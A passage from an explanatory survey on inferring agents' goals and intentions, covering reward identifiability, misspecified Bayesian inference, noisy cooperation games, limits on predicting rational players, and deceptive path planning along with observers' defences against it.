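Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, in one experiment, seeing an irrelevant number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language to make any chosen explanation short.

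Watching the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the argument holds even if the observer knows the agent's complete policy, including what it would do in situations it has never met. That observer can still predict every action as long as the planner stays the same. The result matters if the planner changes or if the observer wants to help the agent. After a map update, the delivery robot will change its route if it was lost, but keep to it if it prefers quiet streets.

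Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. Most of the methods for inferring goals and objectives assume that agents are efficient apart from random errors. The method that estimates how far ahead drivers look allows for limited foresight, but still assumes that drivers plan well within that horizon.

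These assumptions are easier to justify for some agents than for others. An observer watching a stranger's car knows neither its planner nor its reward, but an observer that knows a robot runs a standard route planner can take the planner as given and infer only the reward. If the reward is obvious, the observer can instead infer the agent's beliefs from its behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a study that did this with professional tennis players, who plainly want to win, using their choice of serves to infer what they believed about their chances.

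### Several agents at once

The same objectives can lead to several equilibria, as with the two drivers on the unmarked road, and a single equilibrium can be consistent with many different objectives.

Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a single equilibrium reveals little about agents' payoffs. Two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. An observer that always sees both hunt stag can conclude that neither would gain by switching to hare alone, but learns nothing about either hunter's payoffs when the other hunts hare. The table gives two sets of payoffs for hunter 1 that fit the observed behaviour equally well.

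| Hunter 1's objective | Both hunt stag | Only 1 hunts stag | Only 2 hunts stag | Both hunt hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag only with a partner | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Stag whatever the other does | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

If hunter 2 switches to hare, a hunter with the first row of payoffs will switch too, because 2 is better than 1, but one with the second row will keep hunting stag. Similarly, two drivers who always keep left may be trying to avoid a collision, or may each simply like the left side. If one of them drifts to the right, the other would move right too to avoid a collision, but would stay on the left if they simply liked that side.

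Freihaut and Ramponi propose modelling each agent as slightly random, with better actions more likely, in a way that leaves only one equilibrium. How often an agent picks a worse action then indicates how much worse it is, as when hunter 1 sometimes tries hare. However, the model has to describe the randomness correctly, and the method needs a lot of data. The number of samples in their basic guarantee grows with the number of combinations of actions. With five actions each, two agents have 25 combinations in every situation, and four agents have 625.

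### An intention that is not on the list

An observer using Bayes' rule can become almost certain of a wrong intention if the true one is missing from the list of candidates, as with the robot whose faulty wheel made it seem to be yielding.

Suppose an observer watches a van on a residential street and starts with equal confidence in two explanations. A courier would slow down at 80% of the houses, and a driver passing through would slow down at 30%. In fact, the driver is lost and slows down at half of the houses to look for a house number.

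| Houses passed | Slowed at | Belief in "passing through" | Chance that a driver passing through slows this often or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.80 | 15% |
| 20 | 10 | 0.94 | 5% |
| 40 | 20 | 0.996 | 0.6% |

After 40 houses, the observer is more than 99% sure that the van is passing through. The observer expects the van to slow at 30% of the remaining houses, but it still slows at 50% of them.

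The belief settles on the explanation whose predictions are closest to the truth. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) sets out this result, which Berk proved in 1966, and *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends it to much richer sets of hypotheses. The measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D(h) = Σ P(o) × log(P(o) / P(o | h))

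where P(o) is the true probability of each observation and P(o | h) is the probability under hypothesis h. For the van, D is 0.087 for "passing through" and 0.223 for "courier". The odds in favour of "passing through" therefore grow by a factor of about exp(0.136), or 1.15, with each house.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) explains that an observer can become just as confident when its explanations are equally wrong. If the two candidate rates were 20% and 80%, both would be equally far from the van's actual rate of 50%. The odds would shift by a factor of four towards 80% each time the van slowed, and by the same factor towards 20% each time it didn't. After 40 houses, chance alone would make the observer more than 99% sure of one rate or the other in about 64% of cases.

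To detect a missing intention, the observer has to check both whether its best explanation fits better than the others and how well it fits the behaviour. The last column of the table shows how well each explanation fits. After 40 houses, a driver passing through would have slowed this often only 0.6% of the time, and a courier would have slowed this rarely only about once in 46,000 times, so the observer should doubt both explanations. The statistical test that Albrecht and colleagues proposed for robot partners works on the same principle.

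Such a test can be slow. After 20 houses, the observer is 94% sure, but the result still has a 5% chance of occurring if the van is passing through. An observer that repeats the test at every house also needs a stricter threshold, because each repeat is another opportunity for a false alarm.

The observer can also include "something else" on its list. Suppose it gives this a prior probability of 5% and treats every rate of slowing as equally likely under it. If the van keeps slowing at half of the houses, the probability of "something else" rises to 0.40 after 40 houses and 0.94 after 80. This tells the observer to be cautious, but not what the driver wants. (It would also have helped with the towed pickup in Phoenix, whose movement expressed no intention at all.)

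A longer list of specific intentions makes an omission less likely, but it isn't a complete solution. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* describes a 2007 result by Grünwald and Langford in which the set of hypotheses was infinite and the belief never stopped favouring bad ones, although which one it favoured kept changing. A test of fit also can't detect some omissions until it is too late, as with the data centres' counting schemes.

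### Error or intent

An agent's action may differ from what it intended, as when a robot's wheel slips or a driver presses the wrong pedal. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) study when an observer should excuse an apparently hostile action as an error.

The setting is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. With probability ε, a player's action is the opposite of what the player intended.

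Let *p* be the observer's prior probability that the other player intends to cooperate. The observer sees a defection. This can happen because the player intended to cooperate and slipped, with probability εp, or because the player intended to defect and succeeded, with probability (1 − ε)(1 − p). By Bayes' rule,

P(intended to cooperate | defected) = εp / (εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p))

An error is the likelier explanation if εp is greater than (1 − ε)(1 − p). Multiplying out the right-hand side gives 1 − p − ε + εp. The εp terms cancel, which leaves

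p > 1 − ε

With an error rate of ε = 0.1, an observer that was 80% sure of its partner's goodwill should conclude that a single defection was probably deliberate, because the probability that it was an error is only 0.08 / 0.26 = 0.31. With a prior of 0.95, that probability is 0.095 / 0.14 = 0.68. The prior must be higher when agents are more reliable. If errors occur only 1% of the time, the observer needs a prior above 0.99 to judge a defection more likely an error than deliberate.

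Mahadew and Shock built an agent that makes this inference while learning how its partner reacts, and compared it with one that takes every action at face value. Inference helped modestly against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move, but the advantage disappeared when ε reached 0.25. In the shorter runs used to tune the agents, with ε at 0.10, the inferring agent and tit-for-tat both cooperated in 63% of rounds, compared with 57% for the other agent. The inferring agent's average score was the same as the other agent's.

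When both players inferred each other's intentions, cooperation was high at low noise and then collapsed.

| ε | Prior needed to excuse a defection | Prior the agents learned | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.954 | 80% |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.907 | 60% |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.761 | 25% |

The learned prior was barely above the threshold at the two lower noise levels and well below it at the highest. Once a player wrongly blames its partner for an error, it retaliates on purpose. The partner correctly recognises the retaliation as deliberate and defects in return. Both players then learn from these deliberate defections to expect more, so their priors fall further. Agents that took actions at face value had no sudden collapse, and scored better than the inferring agents at ε = 0.15.

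The agents look at several rounds together, which makes errors easier to recognise. They tolerate up to two defections in five rounds. At ε = 0.15, a player that always meant to cooperate would stay within that limit 97% of the time, and one that always meant to defect would do so only 3% of the time. But if the prior probability that the partner intends to cooperate is 0.761 per round, the chance that it intends to cooperate in all five is only 0.761⁵, or about 0.25, so by then the suspicion is usually justified.

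Slower learning made these spirals less likely. In the tuning runs at ε = 0.05, two inferring agents both cooperated in 82% of rounds when they revised their models of each other every 50 rounds, but in only 16% when they revised them every 5 rounds.

The advantage of inferring intent also depends on the payoffs. It largely disappeared in a version of the stag hunt, where neither player can gain by exploiting a cooperative partner. Merging traffic may be closer to this game, since a driver gains little by cutting in if doing so causes a crash.

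Mahadew and Shock gave their agent the true value of ε, which a real observer would have to estimate. The observer cannot do this from the frequency of defection alone. A partner that defects in 26% of rounds may always intend to cooperate but slip 26% of the time, or it may intend to defect 26% of the time and never slip. It may also intend to defect 20% of the time and slip 10% of the time. To separate preferences from mistakes, the observer needs other evidence, such as how often the same machine slips when it has nothing to gain.

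### When prediction changes what is predicted

An observer that acts on its forecast of another agent's behaviour may cause that agent to behave differently from the forecast. Foster and Young proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that in some games this effect prevents perfectly rational players from ever learning to predict each other.

The main example is matching pennies. Every day, players A and B each show heads or tails. A wins if the pennies match, and B wins if they don't. The prizes are things like an ice-cream cone or a milkshake, so neither player knows exactly how much the other values them.

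Suppose A values a match on heads at 1.01, a match on tails at 1, and a mismatch at 0. If A expects B to show each side half the time, showing heads is worth 0.505 to A and showing tails is worth 0.5. A perfectly rational player always takes the better option, however small the difference, so A will certainly show heads. If B predicts A well, B will expect heads and show tails, so A's forecast of half and half was wrong. If A had forecast tails, A would have shown tails, and B would have anticipated this and shown heads.

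The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The players' interests are opposed, apart from small private differences in payoffs. Chance sets these differences once, before play begins, from a continuous range.
- Without those differences, every equilibrium would require both players to mix all their actions at random.
- Each player always does what is best given its forecasts, however much weight it gives to the future.
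- Players learn about each other only from the actions they observe.

If the private differences are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of its forecasts shrinks to zero, which allows occasional mistakes. The forecasts are of probabilities, so a player doesn't have to guess the outcome of a random choice. Play also fails to come close to an equilibrium. The result holds for every learning rule and every prior.

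The proof begins by showing that two players of matching pennies can't both predict well if each is certain to show a particular side, because one of them would want to switch. At least one must therefore randomise, and a perfectly rational player randomises only when its options are exactly equal in value. A's options are equal only if it forecasts heads with a probability of exactly 1/2.01, or about 0.4975.

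A bases its forecast on the history of play. Only finitely many histories are possible by any given day, so A could make only finitely many forecasts. But A's valuation of a match on heads could be any number in a range, so the probability that it exactly suits one of those forecasts is zero on every day.

This argument covers only players who ignore the future. Players who look ahead could use more complicated strategies, such as rewarding or punishing earlier moves. Foster and Young show that good forecasts would still force both players to randomise for many rounds in a row. Their payoffs would again have to satisfy an exact equation, and the probability of that is zero.

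### Why rational players can also learn to predict

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had reached a more optimistic conclusion in 1993. As Foster and Young explain, Kalai and Lehrer proved that rational players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule will learn to predict each other if their priors contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player's prior gives positive probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy. Albrecht and colleagues' proof that a robot can learn to predict a partner from a library of types builds on this result.

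The two theorems are compatible. If both players' priors contained a grain of truth, both would learn to predict, so in Foster and Young's games at least one prior must almost always leave out the opponent's real strategy. John Nachbar had already argued that the condition is hard to meet. Suppose each player believes that the other shows heads with a fixed but unknown probability, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Acting on this belief, each player shows with certainty whichever side seems even slightly better, and switches when the evidence shifts. Neither player chooses at random with a fixed probability, so both priors leave out the opponent's real strategy.

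This is another case of a missing intention, but adding the right strategy to a player's list may not help. If the player's beliefs change, its best response changes too, and the opponent's list may not include that new response.

Kalai and Lehrer's condition is most realistic when the other agent doesn't adapt to the observer. If a warehouse robot runs one of ten known programs, an observer that considers all ten has the correct one among its hypotheses. The condition is doubtful when the other robot is also learning. Even when the condition holds, the theorem describes what happens eventually, and two cars at a junction may have only a few seconds.

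Foster and Young's theorem, in its strong form, also applies to few real encounters, because it depends on agents that always choose the better option, however small its advantage. If A instead chose each side with a probability proportional to exp(10 × that side's value), it would show heads 51% of the time, not 100%. B could forecast that fairly well, and the proof would no longer apply. People and many machines are at least this imprecise. Drivers also share an interest in avoiding a crash, unlike the players of matching pennies.

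A weaker version of the theorem applies more widely, to any game with a finite number of actions. If the private differences in payoffs follow a normal distribution, there is usually some chance that a player never learns to predict the others' behaviour, because those differences could happen to make the game resemble matching pennies. The chance may be tiny, and the theorem gives no figure for it.

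The problem is most serious in repeated contests between agents that adapt to each other, such as a pursuer and an evader, or rival generators that want to undercut each other. Even there, it concerns what the players can predict about each other, and Foster and Young point out that a player's average behaviour may still look regular to an outsider. In matching pennies, for example, if both players use fictitious play, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach the equilibrium. A market operator might therefore be able to forecast how often one generator will undercut another, even if neither generator can predict its rival's next offer.

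## Agents that hide their goals

A hostile agent that knows it is being observed can choose a route that leads the observer to infer the wrong goal. Researchers call this *deceptive path planning*. Most goal recognisers have no defence against it because they are designed on the assumption that the agent ignores the observer. *WoRD* (2026), which describes a recogniser released in November, still lists this assumption.

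### Why a detour misleads a recogniser

Recognisers that compare plan costs treat wasted distance as evidence against a goal. This works well when agents avoid waste, but an agent willing to travel further can create false evidence.

Suppose a van is driving from a depot to a warehouse 10 km away. A shop is 8 km from the depot and 6 km from the warehouse, and a road joins each pair of places. The van takes the road to the shop, passes it and continues to the warehouse. The observer gives the shop and the warehouse equal priors and compares how much closer the van has come to each. The table uses a β of 0.5 per kilometre.

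| Van's position | Closer to warehouse by | Closer to shop by | Probability of warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the shop | 4 km | 8 km | 0.12 |
| 1 km past the shop | 5 km | 7 km | 0.27 |
| 2 km past the shop | 6 km | 6 km | 0.50 |
| 3 km past the shop | 7 km | 5 km | 0.73 |
| At the warehouse | 10 km | 2 km | 0.98 |

If the van had taken the direct road, the probability of the warehouse would have reached 0.73 after one kilometre.

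The recogniser goes wrong because it gives drivers bound for the warehouse a very low probability of going via the shop. If that probability were one half, the recogniser would give the warehouse a probability of 0.33 when the van reached the shop. The goal would still be uncertain, but the recogniser would give the wrong one a much lower probability.

A recogniser can also lower its confidence when an agent is likely to be inefficient, using a measure that Masters and Sardina define in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*. One kilometre past the shop, the van has driven at least 2 km more than it needed to for either destination. If the observer then lowered β to 0.1, the probability of the warehouse would rise from 0.27 to 0.45. But the measure doesn't help before the van passes the shop, because until then its route is perfectly efficient for a trip to the shop.

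### The last deceptive point

The van can't hide its goal all the way to the warehouse. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina) defines the *last deceptive point* of a route as the last place where another goal still looks at least as likely as the true one. On the van's route, this is 2 km past the shop.

An observer can calculate how close to the true goal this point can be. Let *a* be the distance from the start to the true goal, *b* the distance from the start to the decoy, and *c* the distance between the two goals. An agent on the road between them, at a distance *r* from the true goal, has come a − r closer to the true goal and b − (c − r) closer to the decoy. The two are equal when

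r = (a + c − b) / 2

For the van, *r* = (10 + 6 − 8) / 2 = 4 km. If there are several decoys, the observer calculates *r* for each and takes the smallest. A recogniser with equal priors will rank the true goal first whenever the agent is closer to it than this distance, whatever route the agent took. Guards at the warehouse therefore get at least 4 km of warning, or four minutes if the van is doing 60 km/h. If they need ten minutes to prepare, waiting for the recogniser could leave them too little time.

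This calculation assumes an observer that doesn't expect deception. A person would probably become suspicious as soon as the van drove past the shop.

### False goals and ambiguous goals

An agent can hide its goal by making a decoy look more likely or by keeping several goals plausible. With three possible goals, a decoy might lead the observer to assign a probability of 0.8 to the false goal and 0.1 to each of the others, while ambiguity might leave each at one third. Ambiguity is easier to guard against in one respect, because the observer can tell from its own probabilities that it doesn't know the goal. With a decoy, the observer is as confident as it would be if the agent were really heading there.

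Masters and Sardina measured how much extra travel concealment requires on 50 routes through maps from computer games, with three decoys added to each. They checked whether a standard recogniser still failed to favour the true goal halfway to the point where hiding becomes impossible, and again just before that point.

| Route | Average length | Goal hidden halfway | Goal hidden just before |
|---|---|---|---|
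| Shortest route to the goal | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| To a decoy first, then to the goal | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Straight to the last deceptive point, then to the goal | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| Shortest route that hides the goal throughout | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

Going to a decoy first made the trip 74% longer, but the best concealed route was only 15% longer than the direct one. An observer therefore can't assume the extra distance will deter a determined agent. The first row also shows that the goals of many honest agents are hard to predict halfway through the trip, so a wrong prediction is weak evidence of deception.

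### Observers that learn from past routes

An observer that meets the same agent repeatedly can compare its predictions with where the agent went. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an agent can hide its goal from such an observer. In each of 400 encounters, an agent crossed a grid with five possible goals. The observer was a neural network first trained on honest, shortest routes. It saw the first 40% to 60% of each new route and assigned a probability to every goal. It then received the complete route and the true goal, and updated itself. The researchers repeated the 400 encounters 100 times.

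One existing concealment method worked well at first because the observer had encountered few deceptive routes. But the agent kept taking nearly the same path, and the observer learned to associate it with the true goal. For all the existing methods, the probability that the observer assigned to the true goal rose steadily, and by the last encounter it could identify the goal early in the route. An agent that adjusted its route after every encounter also became predictable, because each adjustment was suited to the observer before its latest update.

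Only an agent that anticipated the observer's learning kept its goal hard to infer. The observer gave this agent's true goal the lowest probability throughout, on grids of 49 × 49 and 100 × 100 squares. The agent's routes kept changing and were slightly longer than those of the other concealing agents. Cao and colleagues graph the probabilities and path lengths without giving exact figures. For comparison, an observer guessing at random among the five goals would be right 20% of the time.

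In another test, a pursuer tried to intercept the agent by heading for the goal the observer rated most likely. As the observer gained experience, the pursuer caught every kind of agent more often, though the rate rose most slowly for agents that anticipated the observer's learning.

After each encounter, the test also gave the agent the probabilities that the observer had assigned to the goals, an advantage the agent might not have in practice. A real observer can keep its predictions secret, and may be able to act without revealing them. The simulated observer also made only one small update per encounter, based on the latest route, so an observer that studied its whole record might do better.

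### Changing the environment

An observer that controls the surroundings can change them so that agents have to reveal their goals sooner. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced a measure for this, *worst case distinctiveness*, which is the largest number of steps an agent can take while still on a shortest route to more than one goal.

In their example, passengers enter an airport at one point and walk to a domestic gate on one side or an international gate on the other. They can walk four steps straight ahead before they have to turn, so the worst case distinctiveness is 4. A barrier that blocks the first step ahead makes every passenger turn immediately, which reduces the measure to 0 without making the walk to either gate longer.

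Keren and colleagues find such barriers in two stages. First, a planner works out routes for two imaginary agents with different goals, counting each step they take together as slightly less than a full step. These reductions total less than one step, so neither agent gains by making a detour to stay with the other. The longest ambiguous path ends where they separate. A search then tries blocking steps on the two agents' routes, since blocking steps elsewhere would not change that path. It rejects any change that makes the shortest route to a goal longer.

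In tests on 710 problems of four kinds, the method reduced the ambiguity in 9% to 47% of problems, depending on the kind, by an average of 1 to 3.5 steps. In the rest, it found no acceptable change or ran out of time.

The measure covers only agents that take a shortest route. Despite the barrier in the airport, a passenger bound for the right-hand gate could still hide the goal by stepping left first, but this would add two steps to the route. Without the barrier, the passenger could have hidden the goal for four steps without taking a longer route. The barrier may even help an agent that shows a false goal because, as Masters and Sardina point out, the agent can start to look committed to the decoy earlier. Keren, Gal and Karpas, in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, extended the method to agents that take inefficient routes, whether deliberately or not.

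### Why the most likely goal is the wrong one to guard

A hostile agent can influence which goal looks most likely. If the observer always guards that goal, the agent can control where the guards go.

One remedy is to give more weight to the goals where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose an unguarded attack would cause a loss of 100 at the warehouse and 10 at the shop, and the observer can guard only one. When the van reaches the shop, the probability that its target is the warehouse is 0.12. Guarding the shop leaves an expected loss of 0.12 × 100 = 12, while guarding the warehouse leaves 0.88 × 10 = 8.8, so the warehouse is the better choice even though the shop looks about seven times as likely. If the probabilities can't be trusted at all, the observer can guard the most valuable site the agent could still reach, but this takes a lot of resources if there are many such sites.

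The observer can also randomise its response, so that no detour reliably sends the guards to the wrong place. Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, studied a defender that strengthens one of two goals after each step an attacker takes. The defender chooses the goal with the higher prior with probability

new progress towards that goal / length of the step

and otherwise chooses the other goal. "New progress" is the amount by which the attacker has beaten its previous closest distance to the goal. Over a complete trip, this adds up to the original distance, so the attacker can't reduce the expected defence at that goal by taking a different route to it.

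Suppose the warehouse has a prior of 0.6 and the defender can add one unit of defence for every kilometre the van travels. On the 8 km road to the shop, the van gets 4 km closer to the warehouse. The defender therefore sends those 8 units to the warehouse with probability 0.5, or 4 units on average. It then sends all 6 units from the last road there. The expected total is 10, the same as if the van had taken the direct road. A defender that guarded the most likely goal would send nothing to the warehouse until the van left the shop, for a total of 6.

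The drawback is that a van really bound for the shop would face only 4 units on average, compared with 8 if the defender guarded the most likely goal. When the goals are weighted by their prior probabilities, randomising still puts more units at the true goal on average (7.6 compared with 6.8).

Rostobaya and colleagues got similar results when they tested the rule on a 10 × 10 grid with obstacles. The table shows the expected defence at the attacker's true goal.

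| Defender's rule | True goal has prior 0.6 | True goal has prior 0.4 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise | 15 | 6 | 11.4 |
| Guard the most likely goal | 8.33 | 15 | 11 |

The average improvement is small, and the two rules performed equally well on grids without obstacles. But the attacker in this test had not planned its routes to exploit a defender that guards the most likely goal. An attacker that did could push that defender's average below 11, whereas no attacker can push a randomising defender's average below 11.4.

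### Evidence that is costly to fake

Observers should give more weight to behaviour that would take an agent with a different goal a lot of extra effort. A vehicle can falsely announce that it will give way with almost no effort, but a van that pretends to be going to the shop has to drive there. Landmarks, the actions an agent must take to reach a particular goal, are useful because an agent can add needless actions to suggest a false goal but can't leave out the ones its true goal requires.

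An observer can sometimes penalize deception. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) studies how to set incentives so that different kinds of agent behave differently. In the van example, the observer could charge a toll on the road between the shop and the warehouse. Drivers going directly from the depot to either place would not pay it, but a driver who went to the warehouse via the shop would. This is more reliable than a nudge, because a hostile agent can easily fake its response to one.

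### Concealment and privacy

Many agents have good reasons to hide their goals. Cao and colleagues give the example of cash trucks, whose routes could help robbers, and Masters and Sardina describe a convoy protecting a passenger from an assassin. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) treats concealment as a way to protect privacy.

A defender can conceal information too. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) models a defender that knows which of several sites is valuable and may send resources to the others to mislead an attacker. This leaves fewer resources for the real site, so the defender uses decoys only when the delay they cause is worth more than the protection lost there.

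Measures that reveal hostile agents' goals also reveal those of everyone else. The airport barrier reveals every passenger's gate. A system that treats detours as suspicious will also mostly flag innocent people. Suppose one driver in 1,000 is hostile, hostile drivers always take a detour, and 2% of other drivers take one because they are lost or running an errand. A driver who takes a detour has only about a 5% chance of being hostile. That may justify keeping a second site guarded, but not treating the driver as an attacker.
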